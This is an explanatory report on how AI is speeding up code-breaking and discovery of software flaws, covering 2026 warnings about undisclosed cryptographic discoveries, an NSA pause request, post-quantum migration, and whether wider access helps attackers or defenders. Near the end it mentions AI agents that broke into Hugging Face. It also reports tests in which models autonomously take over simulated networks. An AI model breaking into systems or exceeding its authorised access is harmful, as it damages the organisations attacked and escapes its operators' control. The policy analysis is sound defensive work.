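Britain kept one of the most important ideas in cryptography secret for more than 20 years. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, showed that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, essentially RSA, in 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key over a public channel. GCHQ published none of this until 1997. Naked Security's *RSA crypto cracked?* (2023) calls the suppression a massively missed opportunity.

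Outsiders had already made the same discoveries independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method for agreeing on keys in 1976, and three researchers at MIT found RSA in 1977. Knowing that a problem has a solution can be a large part of the secret. In both Britain and the United States, someone found a version of RSA soon after learning that such a scheme might be possible. Cocks is said to have needed only an evening after a colleague described Ellis's idea to him.

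The secrecy around differential cryptanalysis is a closer precedent for hiding an attack. This method recovers a cipher's key by studying how small changes in a message affect the encrypted result. IBM researchers had discovered it by 1974, while designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES). The NSA already knew the method and wanted it kept secret because it worked on many ciphers. IBM agreed, and designed DES to resist the attack without publicly explaining why. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990, and IBM confirmed in 1994 that it had known about the method and kept it secret.

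| Discovery | Found in secret | Published by outsiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key in public | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | at least 16 years |

The average gap is about seven years. This estimate may be too low, because agencies could hold older secrets that nobody has rediscovered. It may also be too high, because a foreign agency that found the same thing would have kept it secret too. Three of the four cases are closely connected, so the four together provide less evidence than four separate discoveries would.

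Still, the average can illustrate how faster research affects secrecy. Suppose that a secret is equally likely to come out in any year. If it lasts *g* years on average, the chance that it survives for *t* years is

e^(−*t*/*g*)

| Speed of rediscovery | Average gap | Chance of lasting 6 months | 1 year | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the cases above | 7 years | 93% | 87% | 56% |
| Five times faster | 1.4 years | 70% | 49% | 6% |
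| Ten times faster | 0.7 years | 49% | 24% | under 1% |

Nobody has measured how much AI speeds up rediscovery, so the last two rows are only examples. They suggest that a government might reasonably hope to hide an attack for the months it takes to update a browser, but not for the years it takes to replace codes built into hardware. Britain, for instance, aims to have moved only its highest-priority systems to post-quantum cryptography by 2031.

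### The warnings of November and December 2026

The public story began with rumours. On 24 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in a comment on his blog that he had heard many claims that one or both leading AI companies had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. He did not know how much to believe them, but he was "virtually certain" that the companies were holding back at least one major result in cryptography. He later struck out the comment. On 28 November an app developer posted that he had heard an AI company had cracked 2048-bit RSA, a version widely used in banking, and Elon Musk replied that a few people had told him the same. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* traces the rumours to these posts.

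Small signs then looked like confirmation. On 29 November an Anthropic engineer drew attention to the newly formed Cryptography Incident Review Group. Hours later, an organiser of an MIT workshop changed a session's title from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion", according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. Germany's cybersecurity agency started examining the claims about RSA. Anthropic's lattice papers came out on 30 November. They did not concern RSA, and for about two days the scare seemed to be over.

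On 2 December the US government issued two statements with different tones. The NSA told owners of national security systems, which include those for intelligence, military command and classified data, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to Asianet Newsable's *NSA Accelerates Move to Post Quantum Encryption for Critical Systems*, the NSA said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and that this threat and quantum computing together posed a significant risk to such systems. A joint statement by the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, because a government protecting military secrets for decades has to worry about attacks that an online shop can ignore for now.

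The NSA did not name the affected systems, so people searched its guidance for clues. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agency told operators to find and remove several methods that the government has not approved for their systems, including some that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies. It did not say that any of these methods had been broken. It left the lattice standards unchanged and suggested larger versions of older schemes, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap, so it probably did not expect all RSA to fail soon.

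The Associated Press reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and that the matter was a big deal, but that he could not yet give all the details. Gongora's *Digital security* quotes his reply when someone asked what was affected, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography." Elliptic-curve schemes do the same public-key jobs as RSA with much shorter keys. Prince may have been revealing part of the discovery or repeating the standard advice to replace both.

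The clearest official confirmation came from Britain on 3 December. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said there had been a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He told people not to worry about their bank accounts and said that 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. He also said the discovery was perhaps unexpected but broadly within the scenarios his organisation had been considering. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* calls his statement independent confirmation, but it is only partly independent because the NCSC belongs to GCHQ, which works very closely with the NSA.

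The New York Times reported the NSA's pause request the same day. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the newspaper's sources said the NSA had approached the two companies weeks earlier, before the rumours about RSA had spread. Cornelißen adds, from the coverage, that the NSA had itself spent months using AI to examine cryptographic standards and was keeping the results secret, and that OpenAI had reportedly already isolated its cryptography research within the company.

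The request fits a wider pattern of officials asking, rather than ordering, AI companies to hold back. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described the June request about GPT-5.6 as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. In August officials told the leading companies that the government would review new models for dangers including the ability to break into classified systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA took a key role in a voluntary testing programme that month and that its deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models. The agency was therefore likely to learn early about any model with a new code-breaking skill.

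Two sources told the Financial Times that nobody had broken RSA-2048. A third said the published lattice work was minor and that people were confusing it with more serious, unpublished results from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The public record on RSA is consistent with that. In September an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge, which took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips. By the usual estimate for the best published factoring method, a 2,048-bit key would take roughly 35 billion times as much work, or about a billion years on the same chips. A secret method could be far faster, but the September result is not evidence of one.

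The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda suspected that the discovery affected 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web. In The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), Nic Carter, an investor in cryptocurrency companies, suggested that either an AI company had found a faster way for ordinary computers to solve the problems behind RSA or elliptic curves, or the NSA was broadly worried about the lattice results. The Financial Times report makes the second explanation less likely. Valsorda's guess fits the evidence, but nobody has confirmed it.

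This was the position on 4 December 2026:

| Claim | Who supports it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in use | The NSA; the NCSC says one discovery is new and valid | Officially confirmed |
| There is no immediate and widespread threat | US agencies and the NCSC | Official judgement that outsiders cannot check |
| The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause | People familiar with the matter, in two newspapers | Anonymous; the NSA and the companies have neither confirmed nor denied it |
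| RSA-2048 is not broken | Two sources of the Financial Times | Anonymous |
| Which schemes are affected, and what an attack would cost | Nobody on the record | Unknown |
| Whether the companies agreed to pause, and for how long | Nobody on the record | Unknown |

### The case for quiet repair

DES is the best historical example in support of the NSA's reported request. IBM and the agency knew about an attack, built a defence against it into DES, and kept the purpose of that defence secret. When outsiders published the attack 16 years later, DES already resisted it well. If IBM had published it in 1974, attackers would have had a powerful new method while other ciphers still had no protection against it.

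Supporters of a pause can argue that the need is greater now. If an AI system finds a practical way to forge a common type of digital signature, a criminal who learns the method could use it the same day, while replacing the signatures might take years. Limiting the work to a few people means fewer people could leak it and fewer computers hold it for someone to steal. A pause also prevents the company from making more discoveries before anyone has a fix for the first.

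This argument holds even if the secret lasts only a year. Browser makers and cloud companies could change their systems in that time, and they protect far more people than the owners of old hardware do. The companies that received briefings could start immediately. Six of them, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly backed the call to upgrade, along with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Secrecy also gives some protection to encrypted messages that adversaries have already copied. Adversaries cannot read the messages until they have the attack, and by then many of the messages may be worthless, but diplomatic files and medical records stay sensitive for much longer.

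The comparison with DES has a serious weakness. IBM could fix its new cipher before anyone used it, but the systems affected in 2026 are already in use. To get millions of organisations to replace them, the government has to warn the public that something is wrong, and foreign agencies will learn from the warning that there is a discovery to be found. They may even learn where to look from the list of methods that the NSA wants removed.

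### Trusting an agency that also breaks codes

The history of DES also shows why many cryptographers distrust the NSA. The agency helped protect the cipher against one attack, but it also pressed for a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key. IBM and the agency settled on 56 bits. In 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 found a 56-bit key in under three days.

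Later cases are mixed. In 2006 a US standard included a method for generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. Researchers showed the next year that its designer could have kept a secret way to predict the output, and the government withdrew the method in 2014 after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion that this had happened. But in January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked certificates so that it could be fixed, even though the agency could have used the flaw for spying.

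The NSA has also lost secrets it chose to keep. It reportedly exploited a flaw in Windows for more than five years before someone stole the tool it used. The agency then warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. The thieves published the tool in April, and in May criminals used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. Many organisations had still not installed the fix. A small research team that worked with the NSA on attacks against deployed codes would hold something at least as valuable to a thief.

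A company that gives the NSA a discovery cannot easily tell whether the agency will use it to fix systems or to read foreign messages. The agency may want to do both. It could protect American systems first and delay a wider warning, which would leave other countries and most private companies exposed. The public warning of 2 December is evidence that the agency did not simply keep the discoveries for itself, but it does not show how much the agency held back.

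Outsiders could judge Anthropic's lattice attack much more easily. Members of the review group saw the results before publication, and within days of the papers' release they explained publicly why current systems were safe. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reports that the British agency reached the same conclusion and advised organisations to keep to their timetables. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan also said which designs now looked safer, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

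Nobody outside the briefings can make a comparable judgement about the undisclosed discovery. A hospital, for example, does not know whether to replace its elliptic-curve certificates this month or in three years. Even some of the briefed companies have asked the government for more detail, according to Sabah's *NSA'dan OpenAI ve Anthropic'e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026). The silence also made it easier for the false story about RSA to spread. Ciaran Martin, who once ran the NCSC, said the episode had become "a clown show" because the AI companies had failed to speak.

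Long secrecy can harm people who never hear of the discovery. Differential cryptanalysis was still secret when a Japanese company published a cipher called FEAL. The designers didn't know about this method of attack, and their cipher turned out to be badly vulnerable to it. If AI companies hide a new type of attack, researchers may unknowingly write similar weaknesses into new standards.

### Who else could find the same attack

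The reported request covers only two companies, and the NSA does not control everyone who can do this research. The Tsinghua team had already used cheap AI agents, some running on open-weight models, to attack weakened hash functions. Those results show that capable cryptographers outside the United States have tools that an American agency cannot switch off, but not that the same tools could break a deployed system.

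AI systems have also reached similar results at nearly the same time. An OpenAI model had helped find an algorithm related to Anthropic's lattice attack four months earlier, and two Claude models independently found the same weakness in the SpoC cipher. Models may repeat each other's discoveries more often than people do because they learn from much of the same published research and their users can run many copies on one problem.

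The December discoveries may be another example. The NSA referred to several companies, and the Financial Times attributed unpublished results to both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the two found the same attack within months of each other, a third company could probably find it soon. But nobody has said whether the results are the same. Even if they are, two companies with the best models and large budgets may be well ahead of everyone else.

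It is also unclear whether the request would affect customers. The person who directed the attack on HAWK was not a lattice expert, so a customer might manage something similar. A company could stop its own researchers from attacking ciphers while an outsider asked its model to do the same. To prevent this, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to block such work for customers too, including cryptographers who test codes to improve them.

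Faster rediscovery weakens the case for keeping an attack secret for a long time more than the case for keeping it secret briefly. Governments and companies could adapt the practice for software flaws, in which the discoverer tells the maker privately and publishes after a fixed period, often 90 days. A broken cipher would need a longer period. The checking could follow the model of the lattice papers, with independent cryptographers seeing the attack at the start, confirming that it works, and saying publicly how urgent the repair is. The embargo would end early if someone else published the attack or used it. The NSA could advise on the publication date, but a body with no stake in reading other people's messages would be better placed to set it.

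## Whether wider access helps attackers or defenders more

Temporarily withholding a method for breaking a cipher helps only if defenders can repair their systems before attackers learn it. The wider dispute over access is also about whether defenders can act before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to gain from having powerful AI tools, while Hendrycks and colleagues think some AI capabilities favour attackers so strongly that governments should restrict them.

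With nuclear weapons, the attacker has a large advantage. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles, while Russia deploys more than a thousand warheads that could reach American territory. Governments therefore rely mainly on deterrence, which requires them to know who attacked. Hazards linked to AI differ from nuclear weapons, and from each other, in how quickly people can build a defence, how quickly they can deploy it, and how easily they can identify an attacker.

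| Hazard | Building a defence | Deploying it | Identifying the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear missiles | Decades of work, with no reliable defence against a large attack | Years, for a few dozen interceptors | Usually fast, because satellites detect launches |
| Broken codes | Replacements for the main public-key schemes already exist | Years | Very hard if the attacker only reads messages |
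| Software flaws | Often hours to weeks | Days for a browser, years for some industrial machines | Often possible, but it can take months |
| Pathogens | Days to design a vaccine, months to test it | Months to years | Slow, and sometimes impossible |

### Replacing codes

NIST's 2024 post-quantum standards include a signature scheme that relies on hash functions instead of lattices, so a serious attack on lattices would not break it. Anthropic's November attacks are not nearly that serious. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) estimates that they would take longer than the life of the galaxy to run.

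Installing the new codes is the slow part. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an order President Trump signed on 22 June, requires the most important federal systems outside national security to use post-quantum methods to agree on keys by the end of 2030 and to sign data by the end of 2031. Two days later, the Office of Management and Budget's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) gave agencies until 2035 for their remaining systems. Britain also wants large organisations to finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

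Officials chose the American dates with quantum computers in mind. The budget office thought a sufficiently powerful one might arrive in the coming decade. If an AI system found a mathematical shortcut that worked on ordinary computers, those dates could be far too late.

Agencies first have to find every place where they use a vulnerable cryptographic method, and they have already identified old systems that would be too difficult or costly to convert. Some devices use a key fixed in a chip to check that their own basic software is genuine. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the NSA's warning that such protections can be impossible to update after purchase, in which case the owner has to buy a new device. The budget office wants to make the next change easier by letting administrators choose a cryptographic method in a settings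 file, without rewriting the program.

A connection also needs new software at both ends. Tailscale, which makes private networking software, added a post-quantum key exchange in late 2026, but a connection falls back to the older method unless both devices have the update, as Cornelißen explains. Cloudflare carries traffic between many websites and their visitors. About 73% of browser connections to Cloudflare already use post-quantum encryption, but only 18% of the website owners' own servers support it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*.

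In April 2026 Cloudflare planned to finish its own migration by 2029. On 3 December Cloudflare (2026) moved the target to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research. Google is also using its Chrome browser to speed up change. IT-Administrator's *Cloudflare und Chrome drücken beim Quantenschutz aufs Gas* reports that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting organisations that vouch for websites' identities if their keys rely on P-256, a common elliptic curve. Visitors to websites that have not switched to another provider will see a full-page warning. A few large companies can therefore change much of the web in a year or two, but they cannot do the same for a hospital's old equipment.

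### Data that adversaries have already copied

Replacing a code protects only the messages people send afterwards. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple way to see the consequences. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years until the migration is complete, and *z* the years until someone can break the old code. If the break comes after the migration, the longest exposure is

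*x* + *y* − *z*

If data must stay secret for 10 years, the migration takes 4 years, and the break comes in 8 years, the longest exposure is 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 years.

| When the owner sends the data | When it stops being sensitive | Years exposed after the break |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Year 10 | 2 |
| Year 2 | Year 12 | 4 |
| Year 4, just before the switch | Year 14 | 6 |

Finishing the migration in one year would cut the longest exposure to 3 years. It would not protect data sent today, which an adversary may already have copied. If AI brought the break forward to year 5, the longest exposure under the original schedule would be 9 years.

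Signatures are different, because a forger has to break the scheme while people still trust it, which is why Cloudflare replaced its encryption first. Once someone can break the scheme, though, signatures become the more urgent problem. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* (2026) explains that the most exposed keys are long-lived ones, such as those that sign software, because a thief could keep using them until someone noticed.

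Sharon Goldberg of Cloudflare told Help Net Security that the first attackers with quantum computers would pick their targets carefully because the machines would be scarce and expensive. Ordinary software flaws or careless employees would usually offer a cheaper way in. This is less reassuring if an AI system finds an attack that runs on ordinary computers, because that attack might be cheap from the first day.

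The search for such attacks is already becoming cheaper. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) estimate in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that a team of mathematicians might cost a million dollars for one long-shot idea about factoring large numbers. AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms for a few hundred dollars. Most would presumably be worthless, but an attacker needs only one that works.

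Defenders can use code-breaking AI to search for flaws, just as attackers can. If they find a flaw in a scheme before anyone adopts it, as happened with HAWK, only the designers' work is lost. If the scheme is already deployed, an attacker who finds the same flaw can exploit it for years while defenders replace the code. Wide access therefore helps defenders with future schemes and attackers with existing ones. Restrictions on access, like secrecy, might last long enough for a quick repair but probably not until 2035, so the argument for resilience is stronger for the systems that take longest to repair.

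### Finding and repairing software flaws

Software offers the best evidence that AI can help defenders. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla then released a version of its Firefox browser with fixes for 271 flaws that the model had found. Earlier that year, an older Claude model had found 22 flaws in Firefox.

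Repairs have not kept up elsewhere. More than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview found were still unrepaired when Anthropic announced the model. In late May the company said it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75, or about 14%. Some of the reports were recent, so the share was bound to rise. But many of these projects depend on a few volunteers, who also have to deal with false reports. In January 2026 the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after people sent him too many worthless reports written by AI.

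A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why repairs matter so much. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker's chance of finding a flaw does not depend on whether the defender fixes it.

| Situation | Flaws the defender fixes | Flaws the attacker can find | Usable flaws the attacker has, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 90% | 10% | 1 |
| Both sides use AI, and repairs speed up | 99% | 50% | 0.5 |
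| Both sides use AI, but repairs do not speed up | 90% | 50% | 5 |

In the second row, the defender ends up safer even though the attacker has become five times better at finding flaws. In the third row, the attacker has five times as many ways in as before, no matter how many flaws the defender has found but not fixed. Firefox is closer to the second row, and a water plant that cannot stop its machines for an update is closer to the third.

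The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured what AI can do for an attacker. In one test, an AI agent starts with a foothold in a simulated company network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, while the next-best model averaged 16. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also completed a second test, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts.

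Nobody defended the simulated networks, and the agents were not penalised for setting off alarms. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how the agents would perform against a bank with a good security team. They are more relevant to a school or a small hospital, which may have nobody watching its network. Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about these organisations.

The resilience argument is stronger for software than for codes or pathogens, because so many defenders need the skill. A rule that limited the best tools to a few dozen organisations would leave most software companies worse protected. The nonproliferation argument is stronger for a model that can carry out a whole intrusion by itself, because companies can search their own code without that ability, although security firms use it to test their customers' networks.

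### Designing, testing and delivering biological defences

The AI tools that raise fears about pathogens also help people defend against them. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used protein models during the Covid-19 pandemic to predict which variants would spread well or escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Researchers have since used another model to design more stable versions of a surface protein from H5N1 bird flu, which could help with vaccines, and confirmed in experiments that some of them worked. Other models produced small proteins intended to kill microbes, and 97% of those tested showed activity in the laboratory, though they would need much more work to become medicines.

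Covid-19 shows how little of the delay comes from design. Scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. The last column below assumes that an outbreak starts from one infection that day and that infections double every five days with nothing to slow them.

| Step | Days after the genome | Infections by then |
|---|---|---|
| The World Health Organization publishes a design for a test | 2 | about 1 |
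| Moderna settles the design of its vaccine | 2 | about 1 |
| The first volunteer receives that vaccine | 65 | about 8,000 |
| International target set in 2021 for having a vaccine ready | 100 | about 1 million |
| Britain authorises the first fully tested vaccine | 326 | Everyone, in about 165 days |

The example favors defenders, because the real virus had already infected many people by January. An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved 2 of the 326 days. Trials and manufacturing took most of the rest. Delivery took longer, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

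AI could help more before an outbreak than during one. Researchers could use it to design vaccines against whole families of viruses and complete early trials in advance. It could also search genetic data from sewage and hospital samples for unusual sequences. With the same five-day doubling, detecting an outbreak ten days earlier lets the response begin when only a quarter as many people have caught the disease. Someone still has to collect and sequence the samples, which costs money even in years without an outbreak. Generous and colleagues note a deep historical reluctance to pay for protection against threats that may never materialise.

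An attacker also has to work in a laboratory, and the 2025 trial found that AI helped novices there only modestly. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to prove that a vaccine is safe and then make billions of doses. If AI overcomes the attacker's practical difficulties before it speeds up vaccine trials and manufacturing, attackers will gain more than defenders.

Restricting hazardous biological skills also hinders defenders relatively little. A hospital does not need a model that can make a virus more transmissible, and the few researchers who do can apply for vetted access. The nonproliferation argument is therefore stronger for pathogens than for software, although restrictions work best alongside protections that do not depend on knowing the pathogen, such as masks and air filters. These work against many airborne diseases, and governments can stockpile them.

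### Identifying and deterring attackers

Generous and colleagues, affiliated with Los Alamos National Laboratory, argue that deterrence works only on attackers who think they might get caught. A government that launches a nuclear missile can expect satellites to detect it, and investigators can examine the debris of a nuclear explosion for signs of where the material came from. The researchers expect AI to contribute to weapons that are much harder to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks and diseases whose symptoms appear long after infection. An attacker could also use AI to spread false evidence about who was responsible.

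Biological attacks were hard to trace even before modern AI. In 1984 members of a religious group in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. The real cause became known about a year later, after the group's leader accused some of his own followers. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect, an army scientist who died before any trial. A scientific review later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

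Investigators are often better at identifying who carried out a cyberattack, but naming the culprit may change little. The United States publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry seven months after the attack and later charged a North Korean programmer. The FBI says North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange in February 2025.

Deterrence is least effective against someone who secretly reads messages, because the victim may never find out. Britain read German messages encrypted with the Enigma machine for much of the Second World War, and the German military kept using the machine. The public did not learn the full story until 1974.

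How people access AI also affects how easily misuse can be traced to them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of what customers ask, which is how Anthropic found the five cases of worrying biological research it disclosed in September. Nobody keeps such records for someone who downloads an open-weight model. A government might therefore prefer many supervised users to a few unsupervised ones, and a policy based only on the number of users would not account for this.

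Generous and colleagues point out that a threat of retaliation may not deter an AI system acting on its own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had nothing a government could threaten, but OpenAI did. Penalties could encourage developers to improve security, as long as someone can trace the system to its developer and can still shut it down.

### Giving defenders a head start

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. An attacker could have used it to send people to fake versions of real sites. The main software companies met in secret that March and released their fixes together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers to give users another month before discussing the details, but the details leaked after 13 days. The people who ran the servers had only that long to install fixes that the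 companies had had months to prepare.

Anthropic tried something similar with Mythos Preview, which it initially gave only to a few dozen organisations so that they could find and fix flaws first. Within about three weeks, OpenAI had publicly released GPT-5.5, which finished AISI's 32-step test in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's safeguards limited what the public could do with it, but Anthropic's partners no longer had exclusive access to this level of skill. Mozilla used the head start well, but it was too short for the open-source projects that had fixed 14% of the serious flaws by late May. For them, faster discovery mostly meant more flaws to fix. Nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks the restriction prevented.

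The clearest success came in biology, where few companies had to act. Researchers led by Microsoft privately warned the makers of DNA screening software months before publishing their 2025 *Science* study, giving them time to fix their programs. The improved programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work, but the fix did nothing about suppliers that don't screen.

The code-breaking discoveries of 2026 will test the approach on a much larger group. Cloudflare received a briefing, but most website owners whose servers still lack post-quantum encryption have only the public warning.
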